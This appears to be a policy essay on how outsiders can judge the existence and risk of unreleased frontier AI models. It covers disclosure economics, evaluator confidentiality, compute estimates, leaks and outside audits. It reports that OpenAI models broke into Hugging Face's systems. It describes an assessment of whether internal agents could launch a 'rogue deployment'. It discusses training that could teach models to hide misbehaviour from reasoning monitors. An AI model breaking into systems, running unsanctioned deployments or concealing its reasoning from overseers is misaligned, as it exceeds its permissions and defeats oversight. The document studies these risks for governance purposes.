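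The administration has since turned to another voluntary agreement. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review the audits, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). According to the same article, the Federal Trade Commission is likely to compel testimony and documents from several AI companies it is investigating for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

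In early December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for board reviews by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Baker Botts says the terms send the audit reports to the board committee, and it doesn't mention publication.

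## What an outsider can conclude from silence

A developer's silence doesn't show that it has no hidden AI model, though people often argue that it does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't announce it until the following March, so anyone who made this argument about OpenAI in December would have been wrong. Economists have studied when an audience can safely draw this kind of conclusion from silence, and several of the conditions they found don't hold for frontier AI.

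### How silence unravels

The theory goes back to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can withhold any of them or be as vague as he likes, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law punishes false advertising. The buyer can also tell when he is withholding something. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant, because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever he leaves out. Milgrom credited Grossman with essentially the same argument.

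Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the process with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 tell employers their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by disclosing. Once those students disclose, the silent average falls to 2.45, which gives everyone between 2.45 and 2.9 a reason to disclose too. The next round lowers the average to about 2.2, and the process continues until only a student with a 2.0 has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling.

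Unravelling depends on several assumptions:

- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The audience can verify what it hears.
- Everyone knows that the firm has the information.
- Every firm wants to look good in the same direction, as every student wants a higher grade.
- The audience assumes the worst about silence.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to review only some of the data. The salesman then reports his best results, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. A reader can treat the benchmark scores in a model's launch announcement the same way. If a developer could have published 30 scores and chose 10, the other 20 are probably less favorable.

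### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose a firm's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, outsiders value the firm at the quality they expect, and disclosing costs c. A firm of quality T gets T − c if it discloses. If every firm below T stays silent, outsiders value a silent firm at that group's average quality, T/2. T − c and T/2 are equal when T = 2c.

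If disclosure costs 0.1, firms worth less than 0.2 keep quiet, and outsiders value them at 0.1. If it costs 0.5 or more, no firm discloses, so outsiders learn nothing from silence.

For an AI developer, the main drawback of disclosure is usually that it helps rivals. Companies in other industries seem to act on this concern. Smith cites research showing that firms often redact the contracts they file with the SEC, and that managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, places and dates on calls with investors. The researchers who studied the calls attributed the refusals to a wish to protect proprietary information, a much less alarming reason for silence than hiding a disaster.

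Verrecchia's model assumes that disclosure harms every firm equally, but an AI developer probably helps its competitors more by announcing a breakthrough than by announcing a mediocre result. If the harm from disclosure rises steeply enough with capability, the most capable developers may be the ones that stay quiet.

The number of companies that could speak also matters. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) finds that when disclosure is costly, each informed party discloses less if others can address the same question. A developer that has found a worrying behaviour common to all large models has less reason to announce it if it expects a competitor to do so.

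### When the firm may have nothing to disclose

Milgrom assumed that the buyer could detect concealment, and left the case where the buyer can't to later work. Dye (1985) addressed that case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. He wanted to explain why managers withhold information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings, so fear of rivals can't be the reason. His explanation was that shareholders can't be sure the manager has any such information. A manager who knows nothing can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing.

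Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but there is only a 50% chance that the firm knows its own quality. Disclosure is free. An informed firm discloses if its quality is above some threshold, y. The silent firms are then a mixture:

- Half of all firms know nothing, and their average quality is 0.5.
- A further y/2 of all firms know that they are below the threshold, and their average quality is y/2.

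The average quality of all silent firms is therefore:

(½ × ½ + y/2 × y/2) / (½ + y/2) = (1 + y²) / (2 + 2y)

A firm exactly at the threshold y does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average must equal y. That gives y² + 2y − 1 = 0, so y = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Informed firms disclose only if their quality is above 0.41, and outsiders value a silent firm at 0.41.

Silence is then only mildly bad news, since outsiders would have valued the firm at 0.5 before it had a chance to speak. About 29% of the silent firms are hiding something. The true average value of these firms is 0.21, so the public thinks they are about twice as good as they are. As a result, the firms that really know nothing are somewhat undervalued.

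Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, calls the gain to the concealers the "benefit of doubt". It shrinks as outsiders become more confident that the firm is informed:

| Chance that the firm knows its quality | Informed firms disclose above | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
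| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Outsiders often can't tell which tests a frontier developer has run on its own models. For example, a company that doesn't disclose how much its test questions overlapped with its training data may have found an embarrassing amount of overlap, or it may never have measured it.

Outsiders can learn more from a company's silence if they know that the company has the information. If a law required every developer to run a particular test, silence about the result would look worse, even if the law allowed it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for outside reviews, in which a developer could block the findings but the review's purpose and dates would still be public. Silence also becomes more informative after a rival announces that its model has reached a dangerous level of hacking ability, because people can then reasonably assume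 that other developers have checked their own models.

### Audiences that are too trusting

Even when a firm certainly has the information and can disclose it for free, unravelling requires an audience that assumes the worst when the firm stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do. In its laboratory game, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. If everyone had reasoned as Milgrom's buyer does, senders would have revealed every number except perhaps 1.

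Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about hidden numbers, unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and how much they hid depended strongly on those predictions.

If receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender says nothing, senders gain by hiding a 1 or a 2 and by showing a 3. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so receivers overestimate them by one point on average.

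The finding about feedback is discouraging for AI because the public rarely learns what a developer's silence concealed, and when it does, it is usually months later. Professional investors have more practice at judging companies than laboratory volunteers do, and are probably harder to fool.

Even a perfectly rational audience may also fail to penalize silence. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies audiences with a limited number of possible responses, which can't adjust to every small change in their beliefs. A regulator that must either intervene or leave a company alone is one such audience. Suppose developers' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the regulator intervenes only when it expects a developer's safety to be below 0.4. If nobody discloses anything, the regulator expects each developer's safety to be 0.5 and leaves everyone alone. Even the safest developer gains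 nothing by proving how safe it is, so the silence can continue.

Transparency scores may follow a similar pattern. IBM's high score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index should have made less open companies look bad, but five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a very high one.

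Smith notes that real firms release bad news more often than these models predict. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue if they keep quiet. A report without bad news is therefore more reassuring from a developer that has often published its AI models' failures than from one that never has.

### Why silence about capability is ambiguous

Unlike a student, who always wants a higher grade, an AI developer may want investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless. In 1990 the economist Alfred Wagenhofer studied firms with a similar problem, where good news encourages another party, such as a new competitor, to do something that hurts the firm. According to Smith's summary, Wagenhofer found equilibria in which firms disclose only moderate values.

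A small example shows how this changes what silence means. Suppose developers' capability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and investors value each developer at the capability they expect it to have. Regulators impose restrictions costing 0.6 on any developer that reveals a capability above 0.8. The strongest developers now have a reason to stay silent, as do the weakest, who have little to show. Solving for the threshold as in Dye's case shows that investors value a silent developer at about 0.43, and that only developers between 0.43 and 0.8 disclose.

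No silent developer is in that middle range; each is either weaker than investors think or nearly twice as capable. In this example, silence makes it more likely that a developer is among the strongest, which is the opposite of the inference "if they had it, they would have said so." About 63% of developers are silent, including the whole top fifth, so learning that a developer is silent raises the chance that it is in the top fifth from 20% to 32%.

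The numbers are invented, and a real developer with an excellent model also wants to win customers. When several companies sell similar coding tools, one that says nothing about how well its tool codes is probably behind. The inference is much weaker for a model that a company uses only for its own research, since the company isn't trying to attract customers with it and has good reasons not to alert regulators or rivals.

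Silence about safeguards is easier to interpret, because investors, customers and regulators all prefer good ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers have an incentive to disclose how they use models internally if they want to assure policymakers that they are managing the risks. If a developer won't say whether anyone monitors an internal model, outsiders have reason to suspect that nobody does.

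A developer can show that an unreleased model is very good at mathematics by publishing a proof the model wrote, which anyone can check, but it has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't have a stronger model. A developer with nothing to hide is therefore in the same position as Dye's uninformed manager, and outsiders who want a trustworthy denial have to ask someone else who would know.

### Answers that give nothing away

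Outside evaluators, who sometimes test models before the public hears of them, are best placed to give such a denial. They have usually promised not to reveal what they know, and they can break that promise with an innocent remark.

METR's confidentiality policy, which it described in February 2026, sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it and which developer made it. METR gives each such model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its maker the "playful-panda lab". New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

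Several of the slips the policy warns about can happen without anyone saying anything forbidden. A meeting-room display can show a calendar entry's title to anyone walking past. An employee's bet on a public prediction market about a forthcoming model may move the price. Even confirming that METR does *not* have access to something reveals information by ruling out a possibility.

Suppose a reporter knows that one of five developers has given METR an unreleased model, and asks a METR employee about each developer. If she truthfully says no to four and declines to comment on the fifth, the reporter can conclude that it is the fifth. Each denial may seem harmless on its own, but she can keep the developer's identity secret only by declining to comment on all five.

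Being discreet most of the time isn't enough. Say that outsiders think there is a 20% chance that METR has access to a particular model. Staff always refuse to comment if METR has it, and refuse half the time if it doesn't. After a refusal, the chance that METR has the model is:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

If staff refuse every time, the chance stays at 20% and the reporter learns nothing. US intelligence agencies use the same method when they "neither confirm nor deny" that a record exists.

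Using codenames consistently also means that staff don't have to judge who might be listening or remember which name is safe in which room. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* is looser, and generally lets staff on secret projects say that they are working on one, but nothing more. If most of them say so, an outsider can guess that a colleague who never mentions a secret project doesn't have one.

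METR also restricts what its staff can say about the state of the field. They can compare the measured performance of two developers' models or criticise a published safety policy if they rely only on public information. Except in official communications, they should avoid saying that a particular developer has nothing close to some level of capability, or that no developer has anything close to it.

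Publicly denying that any developer has a model with a certain capability puts a confidentiality promise at risk, even when the denial is true. A METR employee might regularly tell journalists that no developer has a model able to copy itself onto other companies' servers and keep running there. If METR later tests a model that can, she must lie, reveal the secret or stop making the statement. A journalist who noticed that she had stopped could guess why. She can avoid this risk only by never making such statements.

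Confidentiality rules like these deprive the public of useful information. When a false rumour spreads that a company has built such a model, METR's staff may be among the few outsiders who know it is false, yet they can't casually say so. Their refusal to comment may even sound ominous to someone who doesn't know that they refuse everyone. But without the rules, developers would have less reason to show METR their unreleased models, and its staff would then know little more than anyone else.

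The restriction to public information can also mislead listeners. A METR employee who says that the best public models still fail at some task may know of an unreleased model that succeeds. Her remark is an expert's reading of the public evidence, so it doesn't indicate what developers have in private.

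## Clues available without the developer's cooperation

When a developer won't discuss its unreleased models and its evaluators can't, outsiders can still study public evidence of its work. The largest data centres are too big to hide, employees change jobs, website errors can expose information, and a company whose model solves a famous problem usually wants to publicise it.

### Computing power

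Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many basic operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Epoch AI gives a range for each estimate and thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies within it.

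| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate of OpenAI's chip count starts from the company's disclosure that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI added Nvidia's chip models in roughly the proportions Nvidia sold them. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

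The figure for Anthropic is less reliable. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival, and Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have been lower because it expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI also checked the figure against an Amazon campus in Indiana that probably held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic.

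Epoch AI uses satellite photographs and building permits to estimate the size of a site like that. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling fans usually stand outdoors, where analysts can count and measure them. The analysts use the fans to estimate the cooling capacity, then the power the computers use, and then the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. An early estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had misidentified the type of cooling equipment. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it estimates at 200 megawatts probably uses between 140 and 280.

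Epoch AI's catalogue covers about 46% of the world's AI computing, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Finding a building also doesn't reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of a site that Google owns.

Outsiders can use a developer's chip count to estimate an upper limit on what it can train, but they can learn little from it about any one model. If Anthropic had run a tenth of the chips it was estimated to have at the end of 2025 at 30% of their theoretical speed, it could have completed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 16 days. The uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than that number of chips.

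A developer could make its computing capacity look smaller by spreading work over many minor sites or renting through cloud companies under secret terms. There is plenty of other capacity among which to hide this use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million. Developers could also exaggerate their capacity by announcing data centres they might never finish. Spending is harder to disguise once a company must publish securities filings, but a total doesn't show which model the money paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

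### Job advertisements and staff moves

A job advertisement shows what a company wants to work on. If a developer suddenly advertises for twenty specialists in laboratory robots, it is probably planning a project with such robots, but the advertisements don't show whether the plan will succeed. Most frontier developers want similar people, so an outsider learns almost nothing from an ordinary vacancy for a training engineer. A company can also post jobs it doesn't mean to fill, or hire through friends, as Safe Superintelligence did in Tel Aviv.

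Staff moves are more informative because people carry knowledge with them, though the new employer learns far more from a recruit than the public does. RAND describes the ways secret AI methods can escape as broad and "human-centric". Outsiders see only that someone left, and a researcher may leave over money, a quarrel or an alarming test result. Several departures from the same project are better evidence that something happened there, but they don't show what it was.

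### Leaks and the Mythos drafts

A leaked document can reveal that a model exists and what the company thinks of it. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic learned from Fortune that unpublished files from its website were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The company's publishing system made every upload public unless someone marked it private (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). A Cambridge researcher counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were old banners and logos, but the files also included a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos.

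*Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) describes two versions of the leaked draft, identical except for the model's name. One called it Mythos and the other Capybara, though the Capybara version still had "Mythos" in its subtitle. Both described a new tier above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest type of model, that would be very expensive to run.

Anthropic confirmed part of this the same day and published the system card 12 days later, so outsiders can compare the three.

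| Subject | Leaked drafts | Anthropic's reply to Fortune | System card, April 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Training finished | In testing with a few customers | Staff had used it since February 24 |
| General ability | "Dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 in several areas | A "step change", and its most capable model so far | Large gains on most tests, small ones on a few |
| Hacking | Far ahead of any other model | "Meaningful advances", with no comparison to rivals | Could find and exploit unknown flaws in major systems |
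| Release | Security teams first, then gradually wider | Deliberate, starting with a small group | No general release; partners could use it only for defence |

The drafts were mostly right about the model's strength. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic reported scores of 97.6% for Mythos Preview and 42.3% for Opus 4.6. The gap was smaller on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts online. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%, partly because Opus 4.6 had left little room for improvement. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) found that Mythos Preview beat the best competitor in all but one of the card's comparisons, typically by about 13 points. The drafts were less accurate about the release, which they described as widening gradually.

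Counting from the start of staff use, the leak apparently cut the public's wait to hear of the model from 42 days to 30.

A company can stage a leak, which limits its value as evidence. These drafts were also marketing copy, so Anthropic had reason to make the model sound impressive. Staging seems unlikely here, since an unsecured website is an embarrassing way to promote a model that excels at finding security flaws. A commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described how a developer could repeatedly arrange false leaks about huge breakthroughs so that people would dismiss an employee's real warning as more hype. The commenter had no proof that any company does this, but frequent exaggerated rumours would have much the same effect even if nobody planned them.

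### Results from unnamed models

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Mathematicians could check the argument, so it showed that OpenAI had a system at least this good at this kind of problem.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the same model also devised a better schedule for adjusting a small model during training, which then appeared on the public site GitHub. In a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, six record-setting entries in a row cited the schedule. One of them came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The contestants had good evidence that the method worked, regardless of what they knew about the model that devised it.

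An announced result does not show how often the model fails. If a developer tries a thousand open problems and solves five, its announcement can look the same as if it had tried only those five. The announcement may also leave out how much computing the work took or how much people helped. Even insiders find it hard to judge how much the model contributed. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some of Anthropic's staff believed it had made major research contributions on its own. Colleagues who followed up found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

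A developer could exploit this uncertainty by giving a model too much credit for work that the developer's researchers steered, or by publishing the model's work under the researchers' names to conceal the model. Developers are least likely to publish results in AI research, because competitors could use them.

### The July 2026 incidents

Accidents can reveal models that a developer had no plans to discuss. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model".

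Outsiders now knew that OpenAI had a model stronger than its newest product, and that its models could break into another company through previously unknown flaws. The term "pre-release" could easily mislead them, because it suggests a product that will soon be released. Fortune called the first description vague. On July 28 OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had now deactivated.

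A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the prototype was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also one of several research models that OpenAI had begun training in May and June without intending to release them. The account included no general test scores for the prototype, so "more capable" could mean a modest or a large improvement.

The day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed safety problems with the model that had disproved Erdős's conjecture. This was probably a different model from those in the Hugging Face announcement, since it had already solved the problem when OpenAI was starting to train them. The public knew of its mathematical ability, but not that it was built to work alone for very long periods, or that OpenAI had suspended staff access and then restored it to some users. According to Transformer's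 *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, one of the events had happened at least ten weeks earlier.

Hugging Face could report the break-in without OpenAI's help, but the public couldn't learn from that report alone that an unreleased model was involved. If an incident stays inside the developer's own network, outsiders may have nothing to investigate. A stronger model that has never affected another company would also leave no such evidence.

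### How clues combine

How much a clue should change an outsider's mind depends on how much likelier it is to appear if the developer has the capability than if it doesn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a model able to do a certain kind of research, and then finds a clue that is three times likelier if it does. The odds were 30 to 70. Multiplying the first number by three makes them 90 to 70, and the probability is now:

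90 / (90 + 70) = 56%

A second clue of the same strength, from an unconnected source, would make the odds 270 to 70, or 79%. But if the second clue is another article repeating the same rumour, the figure should stay at 56%. Fortune, The Decoder and Quartz all covered the Mythos leak, drawing on the files Fortune had reported. A reader who treated three such reports as independent clues would have gone from 30% to 92% because of a single discovery. Anthropic's confirmation deserved separate weight because the company knew whether the model existed.

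The calculation also works for clues that fail to appear, but then the size of the two probabilities matters as well as their ratio. Suppose outsiders start with a 30% probability that the developer has the capability. They think a leak within a year is 60% likely if it does and 20% likely if it doesn't, because false rumours circulate too. If the year passes without a leak, the probability that the developer has the capability falls to about 18%. If the chances of a leak are instead 6% and 2%, a leak is still three times as likely with the capability, but its absence lowers the probability only to 29%. Outsiders who argue that they would have heard something by now should therefore first ask how often they hear about secrets of that kind.

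### Could a large advance escape every sign?

An advance that needed far more computing power would be very hard to hide. If it required ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the company would have to add about 17 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the new data centres would cost roughly $650 billion. Land clearing would show up in satellite photographs, local governments would receive permit applications, and lenders and chip suppliers would know about the spending well before training began.

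Outsiders might not notice a smaller increase. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer in that position could make one run several times larger by postponing other experiments, without constructing any new buildings. It could also divert chips that serve customers, though customers might notice slower service or tighter usage limits.

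If an advance comes from a better method, satellites may not help outsiders detect it at all. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how each GPT model used to be roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor, until GPT-5 broke the pattern. OpenAI's research prototype in July was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at a comparable scale. Anthropic found that its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where it divided the trend. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, which outsiders could not have discovered by counting its chips. It withheld the details from the public, though it gave outside reviewers more.

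New methods still need large experiments, since an idea that works on a small model can fail on a big one. But a frontier developer can run them on chips it already has, so the main risk to the secret is that someone who knows the method will talk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists such leaks among the common objections to the idea that a company could hide a very rapid advance, along with the likelihood that foreign intelligence agencies would find out. Discovery by those agencies would do little to inform the public.

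Even specialists may be unable to settle the question with today's evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme acceleration of AI progress may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It recommends collecting better indicators of how far AI is automating AI research.

A large advance could plausibly stay hidden for months if it came from a better method, only a small team understood it, and the company used it solely for its own research. Keeping it hidden for years would be much harder, because the company would want to use it more widely, and each new project would bring in more people and more results to explain. But wide use does not always expose a secret quickly. Many of Anthropic's staff had access to the Mythos model for a month, and the public learned of it because someone forgot to change a website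 setting.

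## Outside evaluators who work under confidentiality

Outside evaluators can learn things that satellite photographs and job advertisements don't show, because a developer lets them see internal information. In exchange, they accept limits on what they can publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for this exchange: some safety information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows such evidence to evaluators and has them report their conclusions to the public.

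Outside evaluators who work under confidentiality can learn almost as much about an AI system's capabilities as its developer knows, while the public may learn very little. How much the public learns depends on the terms of the confidentiality agreement.

### What the two sides have to agree on

An evaluator and a developer need to settle at least six things:

- What the evaluator may see. An evaluator with access to a model can test what it does, but needs the company's internal data to check how fast its models are improving.
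- Who picks the questions. If an evaluator only checks a report that the company wrote, it may never look at a danger the report left out.
- Who may redact. The developer may be able to remove any non-public fact, or only facts in categories that both sides fixed beforehand.
- Whether the evaluator marks the redactions, so that readers can see where they are.
- Who can stop publication. If the developer has a veto, the public may see only the reviews it likes.
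- Who can withdraw. If a developer can leave quietly, the public may never learn that an evaluation had begun.

METR has worked on different terms at different times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) checked an argument Anthropic had written. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

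| Term | Sabotage review, October 2025 | Four-company pilot, May 2026 | Acceleration assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Each company's most capable internal models and facts about their use | Internal test scores, training figures, staff surveys, about 15 interviews |
| Who chose the questions | Anthropic's report set the subject; METR asked follow-up questions | METR, after working out the process with the companies | METR, though interviews excluded some sensitive topics |
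| Who could redact | Anthropic, from its own report | Each company, any non-public fact about itself | Anthropic, any non-public fact |
| Did readers learn of the redactions? | Yes, at each place | Only if METR thought them highly relevant to its conclusions | Yes, in general terms, if they mattered to the conclusions |
| Could a company stop publication? | Anthropic reviewed the text for confidential facts and changed nothing | No, but it could leave before approving any disclosure | It could not block METR's overall conclusions |

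### How inspection can expose a secret

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the underlying problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two hostile states could both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each must check that the other isn't cheating. An inspection thorough enough to prove that may also reveal to the other state where the remaining weapons are and how to destroy them.

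In simplified form, let c be the least inspection that would catch cheating and s the most that a state can allow without endangering itself. A workable amount of inspection, m, has to satisfy:

c ≤ m ≤ s

If c is greater than s, no amount of inspection will do, even if both sides sincerely want a deal.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had got rid of most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, partly because it feared that inspections could show the United States how the regime protected itself. This fear was reasonable, since American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on Iraq. Limiting missile launchers in the 1970s was easier for the superpowers because each could count the other's launchers by satellite without learning much about how the missiles worked.

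An AI developer that wants to convince outsiders it is telling the truth about its progress can publish its test scores, but explaining why the scores rose could reveal its methods. An evaluator that doesn't compete with the developer can examine the methods too and publish only the scores and its own conclusions.

But the evaluator then holds the secrets. The United Nations was a third party too, and information still reached Iraq's main enemy. METR works with several competing developers, so it has the elaborate confidentiality policy described earlier. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR's *Updates* discloses two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

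### Conclusions without the evidence

An evaluator is transparent about its conclusions if it can tell the public what it believes, including that the developer is wrong. It is transparent about its evidence if readers can also see the data and judge for themselves. Confidential work is usually much more transparent about conclusions than about evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's progress has doubled in speed, and an evaluator then announces that it has. If evaluators in this position are right 90% of the time, whatever the truth is, the reader's estimate should rise to:

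(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

If they are right only 70% of the time, the estimate rises to 50%. Readers who can't see the evidence can't judge for themselves how reliable the conclusion is, so they have to go by the evaluator's reputation and whatever it says about its methods.

An evaluator can also say which data it asked for, what the company withheld, and whether its conclusions depend on facts it can't publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". These explanations show readers how much they are taking on trust, but don't let them check the conclusions.

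### The October 2025 sabotage review

On August 20, 2025, a small METR team received Anthropic's draft argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, along with Anthropic's proposed redactions. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident about its ability to detect hidden bad intentions.

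The most useful part of the process was a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Staff read this text for signs of misbehaviour, and such training could teach a model to keep those signs out of it. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the published report could have had the same doubt but could not have made Anthropic investigate it.

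METR published the list of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers. It tried to check those answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic asked for volunteers in its internal chat. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was dishonest, but one interview would not have been enough to detect dishonesty.

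Anthropic asked METR to publicly assess its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had given fair weight to the public's interest, and whether the missing facts affected any disagreement between the two organisations. The cuts were small and mostly concerned training methods, and METR thought them reasonable. The only redactions METR found that mattered to its assessment were the computing estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this evidence with METR, without disclosing the evidence itself. METR's agreement that Opus 4.1 was also safe therefore rested partly on facts that readers could not see.

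The two organisations had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked METR's text before publication. METR says this check didn't change its conclusions or tone. Private comments led Anthropic to change its own report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the report, but readers might have thought it had been sound from the start if METR hadn't printed both sets of numbers.

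In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted copy. It published its assessments of two successive versions and explained how they differed.

### The four-company pilot

The Frontier Risk Report was more ambitious because METR made its own assessment instead of checking a company's argument. It covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how staff used and monitored AI.

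METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR assessed the companies on fixed dates, whether or not they were about to release a model, so a developer could not escape scrutiny by keeping its best model internal.

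METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. In some earlier arrangements, METR had needed approval for the whole text.

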